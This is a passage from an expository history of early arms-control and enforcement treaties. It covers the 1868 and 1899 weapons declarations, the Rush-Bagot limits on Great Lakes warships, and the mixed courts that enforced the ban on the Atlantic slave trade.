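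Governments did not always report outbreaks honestly. Cholera returned to Naples in 1910 and 1911, after Italy had promised to report outbreaks. *Naples in the Time of Cholera* (Snowden, 1995) shows that the Italian government concealed the 1911 epidemic. Italy was celebrating fifty years of national unity and expected foreign visitors, and much of Naples's income came from ships that carried emigrants to America.

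## Treaties renouncing particular weapons

In 1868 and 1899 governments signed four declarations giving up particular weapons: explosive bullets, bombs dropped from balloons, gas shells and bullets that expand in the body. Unlike the sanitary conventions, which officials applied whenever a suspect ship reached Suez, a weapons declaration could go unused for decades, until its members were at war with one another and had the strongest reasons to break it.

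### What a treaty can limit

A state that *renounced* a weapon in these declarations promised not to use it, but could still own it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a later treaty of the same kind, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but states could still develop, produce and store them, as AMPEID's *Geneva Protocol* notes. Other treaties limit the number of weapons, or forbid states to possess or develop them.

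| What the treaty limits | What a member may still do | When others can see a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Develop, make and store the weapon | In battle | Saint Petersburg Declaration, 1868 |
| Numbers | Keep the weapon up to a ceiling | In peacetime, if it is hard to hide | Rush-Bagot agreement, 1817 |
| Possession | Study the weapon, unless the treaty forbids that too | In peacetime, if inspectors have access | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
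| Development | Keep the weapons it already has | Seldom before the new weapon is ready | A Russian proposal of 1899, which failed |

A ban on using a weapon requires members to give up the least in peacetime, because each can keep a stock in case the others cheat. That stock also lets a member break its promise very quickly.

One of the oldest well-known bans on particular weapons dates from 1139, when a church council in Rome forbade the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Christian armies kept using them, and a crossbow bolt killed King Richard I of England sixty years later. Another early ban came in 1675, when France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed at Strasbourg not to use poisoned bullets against each other. The church council's ban did not protect non-Christians, and the treaties of the nineteenth century also protected only some of the people soldiers might target.

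### Russia's exploding bullet

Hunters had fired exploding bullets at large game since the 1820s. In 1863 the Russian army introduced one for blowing up enemy ammunition wagons. It was hollow and held a charge that went off when the bullet struck something hard. According to Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, the Russians modified it in 1867 so that it also exploded in soft tissue. Ordinary rifles could fire such bullets, so an army could adopt them without buying new guns. Several German-speaking states developed their own. William Metford, who designed one for the British army and was asking for more money at the time, told the War Office that the universal adoption of explosive bullets was "absolutely inevitable".

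Russian soldiers received only ten explosive bullets each, but their government doubted that men in battle would use them only on wagons. An ordinary bullet was enough to put a man out of action, and an explosion inside him added burns and worse wounds for no military gain. In May 1868 Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to give up the bullets.

Cost was also a motive. Armies had just paid to replace muskets with rifles, and then those rifles with breech-loading ones. Trobec reports that Russia warned of another very costly arms race. The two motives are compatible. If every army had the bullet, all of them would have paid for it and none would have gained an advantage over the others.

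Russia hoped to settle the matter by letter. Prussia asked for a general discussion of inhumane weapons, perhaps because its chief minister, Bismarck, wanted to make the proposal fail by broadening it. Britain and France agreed to discuss only explosive bullets. Sixteen states, including Persia and the Ottoman Empire, sent delegates to St Petersburg that autumn. The United States declined, and Russia did not invite the Latin American states. Nineteen states eventually accepted the declaration.

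### The declaration of 1868

The preamble contains a short argument. In the text that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprinted for the 150th anniversary, ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (2018), it runs as follows:

1. The only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces.
2. Disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve this.
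3. Weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", or make their death inevitable, go further than this object requires.
4. Using them is therefore contrary to the laws of humanity.

This reasoning could apply to any weapon, and the main difficulty is deciding what "uselessly" means. The binding promise is much narrower, covering only projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams and are explosive or carry fulminating or inflammable substances.

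Russia had wanted to keep explosive bullets for use against wagons. The delegates considered banning only those sensitive enough to explode in flesh, or letting armies issue the bullets to selected troops who would fire them only at equipment. Neither rule would have been practical in battle, so the delegates banned the bullets altogether.

The 400-gram limit separated rifle bullets from artillery shells, which every major army used and intended to keep. Trobec rightly calls the figure arbitrary, but a typical rifle bullet of the period weighed about 35 grams, so a somewhat higher or lower limit would have banned much the same ammunition. The delegates also didn't have to agree on how much suffering was too much, since anyone could apply the limit by weighing a projectile. The limit became a problem when later weapons fired projectiles between these two sizes. Trobec notes that the 20-millimetre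 explosive shells now common on vehicles and aircraft seem to violate the declaration, because they weigh well under 400 grams.

The *reciprocity clause* limited the promise to wars between members and released all of them from it as soon as a non-member joined either side. The rule was therefore least likely to apply in large wars. If nine tenths of states had joined and the belligerents were a random selection, the rule would apply in 81 per cent of wars between two states (0.9²) but in only 43 per cent of wars among eight (0.9⁸).

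In the treaty's last paragraph, the members reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" about future improvements in weapons. The Swedish delegation had pointed to the recent invention of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, and said that nobody could prejudge the progress of science. But the members set no date for another meeting and created no office to prepare one, so a government that wanted to add a weapon to the ban had to persuade the others to begin new negotiations. The telegraph union, by contrast, met every few years to revise its regulations.

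### Soft lead at Brussels

At an 1874 conference in Brussels on the laws of war, Sweden proposed extending the ban to soft lead bullets, which tended to flatten in the body and leave wounds like those of an explosion. The proposal failed after the Prussian delegate answered that most continental armies used soft lead and that changing to a harder metal would cost too much.

The Brussels text instead forbade poison and "arms, projectiles or material calculated to cause unnecessary suffering" (quoted in *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*). It did not name the weapons that caused such suffering. The governments never ratified the text, mainly because they disagreed about the rights of occupying armies and of civilians who resisted them. Many still copied parts of it into their military manuals, and the 1899 conference at The Hague used it as a model for rules on land warfare.

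### Three declarations at The Hague

The Hague conference also began with a Russian worry about money. Germany and Austria-Hungary had bought quick-firing artillery, and Russia's war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, wanted an agreement with Austria-Hungary that would let both postpone the expense. The proposal grew into an invitation to all the major powers. Russia wanted only to stop armaments from increasing, as *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) explains, but many people expected disarmament.

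The delegates could not agree to limit army budgets, troop numbers or new weapons in general, but they agreed on three narrow declarations, each with a reciprocity clause like that of 1868. Because Britain objected to some of the bans, the delegates put each ban in a separate treaty, so that a refusal to sign one would not block the others.

| Weapon | Who refused in 1899 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
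| Projectiles and explosives dropped from balloons | Britain | Bombing from the air might end sieges sooner |
| Shells whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas | United States, then Britain | The weapon was untried and might prove no crueller than others |
| Expanding bullets | Britain and the United States | Britain used them, and the Americans wanted a general rule |

The balloon ban lasted only five years because the delegates did not know what aircraft would be able to do. William Crozier, an American army captain, argued that bombs dropped from a drifting balloon would kill people at random, but that a steerable airship might one day hit a military target and shorten a war. A temporary ban let governments give up the inaccurate weapon while keeping the option to use a more accurate one later. Britain's military delegate, Major General Sir John Ardagh, objected even to a temporary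 ban. He had studied the siege of Paris in 1870–71, where he thought hunger had killed more people than shelling, and he believed that accurate bombing could make a city surrender before its people starved.

*Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, lagen.nu's introduction to the gas declaration, traces it to the older customary ban on poison. The American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, voted against it. He argued, according to The Trench, a site on chemical weapons, that a future weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. He also asked why gassing men was worse than sinking a warship at night and leaving hundreds of sailors to drown. Britain had offered to accept the ban if everyone else did, so Mahan's vote kept Britain out too.

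### Expanding bullets and British interests

By 1899 a technical change had removed the Prussian objection of 1874. Smokeless powder drove bullets so fast that lead needed a metal jacket to survive the barrel. A jacketed bullet was narrower, kept its shape and often left a small, clean wound. Maartje Abbenhuis, Branka Bogdan and Emma Wordsworth describe the effect on the law in a 2022 article on "humanitarian bullets", on which Trobec relies. Armies could now point to a standard bullet that stopped a soldier without tearing him apart, which made the extra damage from an expanding bullet look superfluous. Other armies had already changed their ammunition for reasons of their own, so a ban would require no further change from them.

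After fighting at Chitral, on India's northern frontier, in 1895, British officers complained that their new bullet passed through enemies without stopping them. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a version with the lead exposed at the tip, which made it spread on impact. British troops used expanding bullets in India and Sudan, and newspapers reported the wounds. The Swiss and Dutch delegates raised the subject at The Hague, although it was not on Russia's programme.

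Ardagh told the conference that a civilised soldier lay down when a small bullet hit him, but that a "fanatical barbarian" kept charging. The Russian delegate Arthur Raffalovich replied that this distinction was contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

The medical evidence against the dum-dum bullet was weaker than its critics assumed. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, describes an experiment that influenced the debate, in which the surgeon Paul von Bruns of Tübingen fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. Sir Alexander Ogston, a British surgeon, objected that these were soft-nosed German hunting bullets, not dum-dums. He also argued that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, and that all modern bullets were cruel. Crozier complained that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without proof. But Ardagh did not tell the delegates that factories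 in Britain were making another expanding bullet, whose effects were much closer to those von Bruns had found.

Crozier wanted to ban all bullets that caused unnecessary injury. Other delegates answered that belligerents would never agree on which ones did, so the conference defined the banned bullets by their construction, as those with a hard envelope that did not entirely cover the core or that had cuts in it. A rule like this is easier to apply but also easier to evade. Ardagh predicted that an inventor could build a bullet that complied with it and wounded just as badly. In 1914 the surgeon W. F. Stevenson made a similar point about Germany's new pointed bullet, which had a complete jacket but tended to tumble inside the body.

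### Humanity or military advantage?

The Red Cross treats the 1868 declaration as a humanitarian victory. ICRC's *St. Petersburg Declaration* credits it with principles that still govern the law of war and calls it the first official renunciation of an inhumane weapon, though this overlooks the agreement of 1675. The historian Scott Keefer, whose work Trobec and Chas both use, thinks strategic interests explain the declarations better.

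Keefer's evidence comes largely from British diplomatic papers. In 1868 the British ambassador in St Petersburg wrote that Britain had the smallest army of the great powers but unmatched wealth and inventive talent, so any limit on applying science to war would weaken it relative to the others. Britain allowed its delegate to sign the declaration only after confirming that it was reciprocal and would not apply in Central Asia.

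A government that cared about suffering might still want a reciprocity clause, to avoid being the only side to hold back. A clause written just for that purpose would have released a member when its enemy used explosive bullets, whereas the 1868 clause left members free to use them against people who had none. Governments had already written a humanitarian treaty without an explicit reciprocity clause, the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected wounded soldiers.

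The clause also helps to explain Britain's refusal to sign in 1899. Ardagh defended expanding bullets as necessary in colonial wars, but the Hague declaration would not have restricted them there, because the peoples Britain was fighting could not claim its protection. Keefer concludes that Britain wanted expanding bullets for a European war. Ardagh admitted in a memorandum that he would have accepted the ban if he had been sure that the standard English bullet was good enough for "civilized warfare".

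That memorandum is good evidence about Britain but weaker evidence about the other states. Russia, Switzerland and the Netherlands had no expanding bullets to protect, so they may have supported the ban both because the wounds horrified them and because it took a weapon from a rival. Britain may also have feared that signing would make its colonial use of the bullet look shameful even where it was legal. Chas argues that ethical objections and military interests both shaped the outcome. Even Keefer's evidence leaves room for ethical objections, since Ardagh would have had no reason to hide what British factories were making if nobody had minded the wounds.

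### How the bans fared in war

France and Prussia had both accepted the 1868 declaration when they went to war in 1870, and accusations about explosive bullets soon followed. Neither army adopted them as normal ammunition. The declaration faced a harder test in the First World War, when pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets to ignite hydrogen-filled airships. These bullets weighed far less than the declaration's 400-gram threshold. Pilots were aiming at the airship, much as Russian riflemen had aimed at wagons, so in practice armies returned to the partial ban that Russia had first proposed.

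The balloon ban had an easier start. The Government of the Netherlands, which holds the treaty, records in its list *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* that the ban ended for every member on 4 September 1905. Japan and Russia, both members, had been at war since February 1904 and signed their peace treaty the day after the ban expired. Neither had bombed the other from the air, but they hardly had the means to do so. China ratified the ban in November 1904, less than ten months before it expired.

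In 1907 a second Hague conference renewed the 1899 ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons. The renewal was to last until the close of a third conference, according to the text in FCDO's *Declaration prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), but the third conference never met. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, the renewed ban is therefore still formally in force, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all accepted the first ban but did not ratify the second. Aircraft had improved a great deal since 1899. Britain had not accepted the first ban, and it probably ratified the second because France and Germany were now ahead in aviation and bombers were a serious threat to an island that relied on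 its navy.

An Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911, and German airships bombed Liège in August 1914. Neither attack broke the declaration, because Italy and Germany had not ratified it. As intended, the five-year limit had let governments reconsider once they knew more, and they had learned that the weapon might be useful.

Germany and its opponents had all accepted the gas declaration by 1914. French troops carried tear-gas cartridges early in the war, and Germany tried shells that mixed an irritant with shrapnel, so that spreading gas was arguably not the shells' "sole object". On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. They had fired no projectile, so Germany could claim to have kept to the text of the declaration.

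In the House of Commons, a member named Denman asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded in Hansard (1915) that the declaration forbade only projectiles, but said its purpose was obviously to prevent the spreading of gas by any means. Britain released chlorine from its own cylinders that September. Both sides later fired huge numbers of gas shells, which the declaration did forbid, so the loophole mattered less than it first seemed, though it made it easier to start using gas. When the United States, which had refused the declaration, entered the war in 1917, the reciprocity clause formally released every remaining member.

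Defenders of gas later argued that it was humane by the standard of 1868. Britain listed 180,983 soldiers as gassed, and according to The Trench no more than 6,062 died, about 3.3 per cent. An American article of 1935 put the death rate at 2 per cent for American gas casualties and 24 per cent for men wounded by bullets or shrapnel. These figures do not measure how badly the survivors suffered or how long they were ill, but they do show that "inevitable death" poorly described what people found horrifying about gas. Governments banned its use again in 1925, this time by any means, and the ICRC's *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases* traces the prohibition to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

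The ban on expanding bullets was the most successful, although Britain, the state it was aimed at, had refused to sign. When Britain went to war with the Boer republics in South Africa in October 1899, neither side was bound by the ban. The British army nevertheless went back to fully jacketed ammunition, and the *Daily Mail* praised the government for it. One of the expanding bullets had also shown mechanical faults in hot weather, so the decision was not purely a response to public opinion. But in 1907 Sir Edmond Elles, a British military delegate, wrote that Britain had abolished the bullets because of the declaration. Letters in FCDO (1907) record that Britain formally joined the gas and expanding-bullet declarations that August.

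Abbenhuis (2026) notes in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* that hunters and police forces adopted expanding bullets after 1899, while "dum-dum" became a word for condemning an enemy. A German postcard from about 1916 accuses Germany's enemies of firing them. Such accusations suggest that governments expected the public to find the bullets disgraceful, but they are poor evidence that soldiers used them, especially since ordinary bullets could cause similar wounds at close range. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets in war a crime, though Chas points out that the United States still does not accept a complete ban.

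### Do states ban only weapons they can do without?

A sceptic might say these treaties changed little, because states renounce only weapons of marginal use. Ardagh made an early version of this argument in 1899. He thought the ban on explosive bullets had lasted because the bullets had never become important to tactics, and that states would abandon any broader ban once a new weapon was worth having.

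Much of the record supports him. In 1874 governments refused to give up soft lead, which their armies used, but in 1899 they gave up a kind of bullet that only Britain used. The other states could sign without losing anything and might disarm a rival, whereas Britain would have been the only one to lose a weapon. The bans on gas and bombing covered weapons that barely existed, and both failed within sixteen years, once the weapons worked.

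But the argument becomes circular if the only evidence that a weapon was marginal is that states gave it up. Its usefulness has to be judged separately, for example by what soldiers thought of it beforehand. By that measure, the explosive bullet is a doubtful example of a marginal weapon. Metford expected every army to adopt it, and several were developing it. It would have done for rifles what explosive shells had already done for artillery. If the ban was part of the reason armies never built their tactics around the bullet, it helped make the bullet marginal. Nobody can tell how much, because no great power outside the declaration went on to develop the bullet and show what it could do.

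Expanding bullets are a better counterexample. British officers wanted them, had used them in battle and considered them worth a diplomatic quarrel, but Britain still gave them up. But it had an adequate substitute, the jacketed bullet that everyone else used. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Ardagh's: states will sometimes give up a useful weapon if they can manage without it and keeping it embarrasses them. In 1915 the German army had no substitute for gas, which it hoped would break a stalemate that bullets and shells had not.

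### Warships on the Great Lakes

Half a century before the Saint Petersburg Declaration, Britain and the United States had limited a weapon of proven value, their warships on the Great Lakes. In the War of 1812 their fleets fought for control of the lakes, which lie on the border between the United States and what was then British Canada. On Lake Ontario each side built larger and larger ships. By the end of the war Britain had one with 112 guns, more than Nelson's *Victory* carried, and the Americans had begun two of comparable size. None of these ships could leave the lake, because rapids and waterfalls cut it off from the sea.

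Neither government wanted to pay for this in peacetime. In April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting American secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British envoy, exchanged notes limiting both fleets. Britain was accepting an American proposal from the previous August, according to the text published by the Government of Canada. Each side could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. President Monroe published the terms a year later in *A Proclamation*, after the Senate had approved them. Either government could withdraw with six months' notice.

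The agreement had no inspectors and did not need them at first. A warship took months to build in a yard beside the water, where merchants and fishermen from both countries constantly passed by. Suppose a ship takes 180 days to finish and the other side notices after 20. If the other side immediately starts an equal ship, the cheater is ahead for only 20 days. In terms of the earlier cooperation payoffs, a breach on the lakes therefore brought little gain before the other side responded. An army that secretly stores forbidden bullets, by contrast, can keep its lead until the first battle.

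Britain and the United States had begun laying up their ships when the war ended, and Rush-Bagot made it safe to leave them that way. The Mulroney Institute, a Canadian centre for the study of government, reports that people remember it as one of the world's most effective disarmament agreements. The institute also reports that it is said to have ended the naval race, which slightly overstates its effect. The agreement did not limit defences on land. Britain built a new fortress at Kingston, on Lake Ontario, and spent heavily on the Rideau Canal, which let it move troops and supplies to the lake without passing under American guns on the St Lawrence. The Americans kept the hull of one of their giant unfinished warships under a shed at Sackets Harbor until 1883.

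Both governments broke the limits. After rebellions in Canada in 1837, American sympathisers raided across the border, and Britain armed more vessels than the agreement allowed. Britain told Washington that this was temporary and defensive. The United States responded with the *Michigan*, an iron steamer launched in 1843 that was more than five times the permitted size. Britain protested, and the ship went into service with a single gun.

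The most serious crisis came during the American Civil War. In September 1864 Confederate agents operating from Canada seized two steamers on Lake Erie, hoping to free prisoners held on an island. That November the United States gave six months' notice that it would end the agreement. It reversed that decision in March 1865, when the war was nearly over and Canada was taking steps to control the border. With a shorter notice period, the agreement might have ended before tensions eased.

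In the 1890s, American shipbuilders on the lakes wanted contracts for the growing ocean navy, but the agreement forbade them to build warships there, even for use elsewhere. The two governments discussed a revision but did not complete one. Later they let training ships exceed the limits, and during the Second World War they agreed on interpretations that allowed Canadian and American yards on the lakes to build and arm vessels for service at sea. The 1817 exchange of notes remains in force.

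## Enforcing the ban on the Atlantic slave trade

In 1817, a few months after the Rush-Bagot notes, Britain signed treaties with Portugal and Spain that let each side's warships stop the other's merchant ships in peacetime and take them before a joint court. A ban on the slave trade needed this kind of enforcement because the traders were private merchants scattered across an ocean, and several of their governments preferred not to catch them. The Rush-Bagot agreement was easier to check because each government could watch the other's shipyards on the Great Lakes.

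*Enforcement* here means detecting a possible breach, judging whether it is one, and penalizing the offender. The chances of success at each stage multiply. If patrols find half the offenders, courts convict half of those, and officials carry out half the sentences, only one offender in eight is penalized.

### A declaration without a date

On 8 February 1815, eight governments at the Congress of Vienna declared the slave trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality". They were Austria, Britain, Prussia, Russia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden (Oxford University Press, 2015), along with France. According to the encyclopedia entry *Brussels Declaration*, they also recognised an obligation to abolish the trade. But the text let each power choose its own date for abolition and provided no patrols, court or penalty. In *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human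 Rights Law*, Martinez calls the declaration soft law at best and "cheap talk" at worst.

Austria, Prussia and Russia had no significant maritime empires, so they had little to lose by supporting abolition. France, Portugal and Spain had colonies that bought slaves, and they resisted a deadline for ending the trade. Castlereagh, who negotiated for Britain, privately doubted that one country should force abolition on others. But in 1814 more than 750,000 people, in a country of about 12 million, signed petitions against a peace treaty that allowed France five more years of slave trading. Forrest argues that abolition was first a domestic public relations problem for the British government and then a diplomatic one.

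Britain had the world's strongest navy but could not impose the ban alone. During the Napoleonic Wars, its warships had stopped foreign slave ships under a belligerent's right to search for enemy goods. In December 1817, a British court ruled in the case of the French ship *Le Louis* that no such right existed in peacetime. The court accepted that French law prohibited the trade, but held that this did not entitle a British officer to search a French ship. In peacetime, Britain therefore needed the consent of each government whose ships it wanted to stop.

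### Treaties with a right of search

The Netherlands consented readily in an 1818 treaty, but Spain and Portugal wanted money. Britain promised Spain £400,000. The *Treaty concerning the slave trade* made this payable in London in February 1818, more than two years before Spain's complete ban took effect. Portugal was to receive £300,000 that Britain had promised it in 1815. Paying early left Britain with little leverage over either government, and British diplomats spent years reminding both of the money.

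The treaties covered different waters. The Dutch ban applied everywhere, and the Spanish one did from May 1820. Portugal gave up the trade only north of the equator, which left open the routes that supplied most of the slaves in Brazil.

Either side's navy could search the other's ships, though British vessels made the vast majority of captures. Only officers ranked lieutenant or above could conduct a search, and they had to do it "in the most mild manner". A captor was liable for damages if the capture proved unlawful; otherwise, he and his crew received a share of the prize money. The commander of one successful ship earned £2,628 this way between 1839 and 1843.

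The mixed commissions, the courts that judged the captured ships, opened in 1819 in Freetown (Sierra Leone), Havana, Rio de Janeiro and Suriname. Each country appointed a judge and an arbitrator. If the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose which arbitrator would cast the deciding vote, and nobody could appeal. If each arbitrator always sided with his own country's judge, a judge determined to protect his country's slave traders could save only half of them on average, because the draw was equally likely to pick either arbitrator.

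In practice such a judge was often absent. Brazil joined the system in 1826 in return for British recognition of its independence, and the British-Brazilian court at Freetown heard 109 cases. British judges decided 81 alone. A Brazilian judge took part in the other 28, agreeing with his British colleague in 18 and disagreeing in 10. In all ten disagreements, the arbitrator backed the judge from his own country. Tropical diseases killed many of the Europeans who served on these courts. Britain replaced its officials promptly, but other governments left their seats empty for long periods.

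### The *Activo*, from search to judgment

On 1 February 1826 HMS *Atholl* captured the Brazilian ship *Activo* with 163 captives on board. The navy usually put a junior officer and a small crew on a captured ship to sail it to the nearest court, which in this case was at Freetown. There the captor handed over the ship's papers and a sworn account of the capture. The court's registrar asked witnesses a standard list of questions and passed their answers to the judges in writing.

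Haslam's *International Criminal Law and Legal Memories of Abolition* recounts how six of the captives gave evidence establishing that the traders had bought everyone on board north of the equator, which made the voyage illegal. But the *Atholl* had captured the ship south of the equator, where the treaty gave it no right to do so.

The captives had to wait on board for a decision, without enough food. In late April, worried that the court might not free them, they rose up and escaped to the shore. The captor asked for them back, but the acting governor, Macaulay, refused. The court then ordered the return of both the ship and the captives to the owner, and Macaulay still refused. In July the judges awarded the owner compensation for the ship, but left the two governments to decide whether he should also be compensated for the captives. Lawyers in London advised that the captives should have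 gone back to him.

Haslam concludes that the treaties gave captives no right of their own to freedom. Their release depended on whether the navy had captured the ship lawfully. These limits on captures reassured governments that feared British control of the seas, but they also meant that captives on an unlawfully captured ship could be denied release.

The *Maria da Gloria* had more than 400 captives on board when a British ship caught it. The court at Rio ruled that the ship was Portuguese and so outside the court's authority. A British crew took it back across the Atlantic to Freetown, where in 1834 the judges found that the capture had taken place south of the equator and let the ship go. It left for Brazil again with its captives. Both judges were British, and they wrote to London that "as men, our feelings have been greatly distressed". Their decision is good evidence that the court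 did not automatically approve the Royal Navy's captures.

When the judges condemned a ship, officials auctioned it and the two governments divided the proceeds. Some buyers put the ships back into the slave trade, so officials later broke up some condemned ships and sold the pieces. The court could not try the crew, and in 1841 the commissioners at Freetown complained that these sailors, once free, helped to man the next slave ships.

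### False flags and empty ships

The reciprocity clauses of the weapons declarations released everyone from the ban when a non-member joined a war. Non-members weakened the slave-trade ban differently, because traders could use their flags to avoid capture. A ship might carry both French and Portuguese colours and papers, showing the Portuguese flag to a French warship and the French flag to a British one. The courts responded by judging a merchant's nationality by where he lived and did business rather than by his ship's flag, which let them condemn a ship with Portuguese papers as Spanish.

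At first a court could condemn a ship only if captives were on board when the navy caught it. Suppose a slave ship waits 60 days off the African coast, then loads captives and needs three days to get clear, and a patrol has a 2 per cent chance of finding it on any given day. If the navy can seize the ship only during the last three days, the chance of catching it is about 6 per cent (1 − 0.98³). If the navy can seize it on any of the 63 days, the chance is about 72 per cent.

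*Equipment clauses* let courts condemn a ship fitted out for the trade. The evidence included chains, planks for a slave deck, and far more food and water than the crew needed. Spain accepted such a clause in 1835. Slave ships soon used the Spanish flag less and the Portuguese flag much more, though the trade as a whole was also growing.

Britain then began seizing ships on doubtful legal grounds. In 1839 its judges started condemning Brazilian ships that carried no slaves, although Brazil had not ratified an equipment clause. Martinez thinks the Brazilian judges who objected probably had the better legal argument. That year Parliament also authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and take them to purely British courts. Portugal called this a flagrant violation of international law, but in 1842 it signed a broader treaty with an equipment clause. Many traders began sailing under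 no flag, which meant that any navy could board their ships but no country could easily claim the right to punish the crew.

### Ships condemned and people released

Martinez calculated the results from a database of slave voyages:

| Court | Ships condemned | Ships released | Share condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freetown | 484 | 29 | 94% |
| Havana | 48 | 7 | 87% |
| Rio de Janeiro | 25 | 14 | 64% |
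| Luanda | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Cape Town | 5 | 0 | 100% |

The courts released nearly 80,000 people, about 65,000 of them at Freetown. They also condemned at least 225 ships that had no captives on board. These ships could have carried 90,000 people, at an average of 400 each, but traders may have sent some of those people on other ships.

According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, slave traders shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, or 2.1 million in total. That is about 26 for each person the courts released. Eltis (2009), in *Was Abolition of the U.S. and British Slave Trade Significant*, finds that by the 1820s the trade had almost returned to its late-eighteenth-century peaks, though he still considers the attempts at suppression important. By Eltis's earlier figures, which Haslam cites, authorities condemned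 1,635 slave ships, or treated them as condemned, between 1808 and 1867. The mixed commissions handled only 572 of these, and British and other national courts handled most of the rest.

Between 1830 and 1845, 18.8 per cent of known slave voyages ended in a mixed court. Martinez warns that this figure is probably too high, because court records are one of the sources for the database of voyages. Even if the figure is right, the risk was not enough to stop the trade. Suppose a voyage costs £10,000, patrols catch one ship in five and the court condemns 94 per cent of those. The trader loses his money on about 19 per cent of voyages, so he breaks even if each successful voyage makes a profit of about £2,300. Patrols pushed up the price of slaves, but planters kept buying as long as sugar and coffee paid well enough.

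### What it cost Britain, and why Britain paid

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its campaign, mainly to disease, and that the campaign cost it 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Norway, the most generous foreign aid donor in their comparison, gave 1 per cent between 1975 and 1996.

Obeying the ban cost Britain far more than enforcing it on others. The navy's patrols, the diplomats and the courts together cost 0.05 per cent of national income. The largest costs were the business Britain lost by leaving the slave trade (0.55 per cent) and lower exports to its own West Indian colonies (0.54 per cent). Both are estimates of what Britain would have earned if it had kept trading in slaves and using them. The items in the table add up to 1.95 per cent. They match the stated total only without the 0.17 per cent for lost exports to West Africa,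 which may overlap with the lost slave trade.

Kaufmann and Pape explain this persistence mainly by domestic politics. The core of the abolitionist movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and 6 per cent by the mid-1830s. Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption in English life for which God would punish the nation. They were also well organised, and the main parties were often evenly matched. If one party has 48 per cent of the vote and the other 46, a group with the remaining 6 per cent can decide who governs.

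Gwee and Tan put more weight on conviction. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), they examined votes on whether to end the patrols and found that support for the patrols came mainly from principled opposition to the slave trade. Both accounts can be right, because Gwee and Tan explain the votes, while Kaufmann and Pape explain how a small movement gained so much influence over governments. In March 1850 the House of Commons voted 232 to 154 against a motion to withdraw the patrols and leave the treaties.

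Economic interest also played some part. Once Britain had banned its own slave trade, its West Indian planters wanted their foreign rivals to lose their supply of slaves too. But by the late 1830s, when Britain pressed other countries hardest, the planters had little political influence, and most British consumers would have gained from cheaper slave-grown sugar.

### Did the courts end the trade?

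Martinez calls the mixed commissions the first international human rights courts. The Nation's *Of Deserts and Promised Lands*, a review of her later book, calls the commissions a minor episode. Nelson (2015), in *Liberated Africans in the Atlantic World*, reports that most scholars have seen them as a step towards abolition that did not deter traders. William Smith, a former judge at Freetown, told Parliament in 1848 that the effort had failed because demand for slaves would always create a supply.

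Brazil is the best test. The treaty behind its mixed courts expired in 1845, and the British Parliament authorised the navy to take Brazilian slave ships to British courts instead. Seizures rose sharply, but so did the trade, partly because Britain had cut its duties on Brazilian sugar. In 1850 British warships began attacking slave ships inside Brazilian waters and harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade and started to police the landing and sale of captives. Imports fell from more than 30,000 people in 1850 to 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853.

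British force largely explains why Brazil acted when it did, though public opinion there had also been turning against the trade. But the trade fell suddenly because Brazil closed its market. By stopping sales on shore, the government made every voyage unprofitable, including those that patrols would have missed. One of the last slave ships to reach Brazil, the *Mary E. Smith*, arrived with about 400 captives and could not find anywhere to land them. The courts had no part in this, although the earlier treaties had helped by making it hard for Brazil to defend the trade openly.

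In Cuba, the last large market, the American flag was a greater obstacle. The United States had banned the trade and in 1820 made it punishable by death, but it would not let British officers search its ships. Such searches had been one of the main causes of the War of 1812. President James Monroe also thought the mixed courts incompatible with the Constitution. In 1842 the United States agreed to keep its own squadron off Africa. The US Navy captured 103 slave ships between 1837 and 1862, but the courts imposed the death penalty only once. For many years American law did not cover slave ships without captives aboard, so a ship could sail to Africa under the American flag and switch flags after taking captives on board.

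The Civil War changed American policy. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln's government wanted to end the slave trade and to keep Britain from helping the Confederacy. The secretary of state, William Seward, accepted a British proposal for mutual search and mixed courts, on the condition that it appear to be an American idea. British diplomats produced false correspondence to support this story, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously.

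The new courts, in New York, Freetown and Cape Town, never heard a case. Martinez sees this as a sign of success, since traders had lost their last safe flag, and she considers the treaty the catalyst for the end of the Cuban trade. The lack of cases shows that traders stopped using the American flag, but not that the treaty ended the trade. Sugar prices fell in the same years, the Cuban authorities became stricter, and slavery itself seemed likely to end soon. Kaufmann and Pape date Cuba's decision to enforce its own ban to 1867, five years after the treaty.

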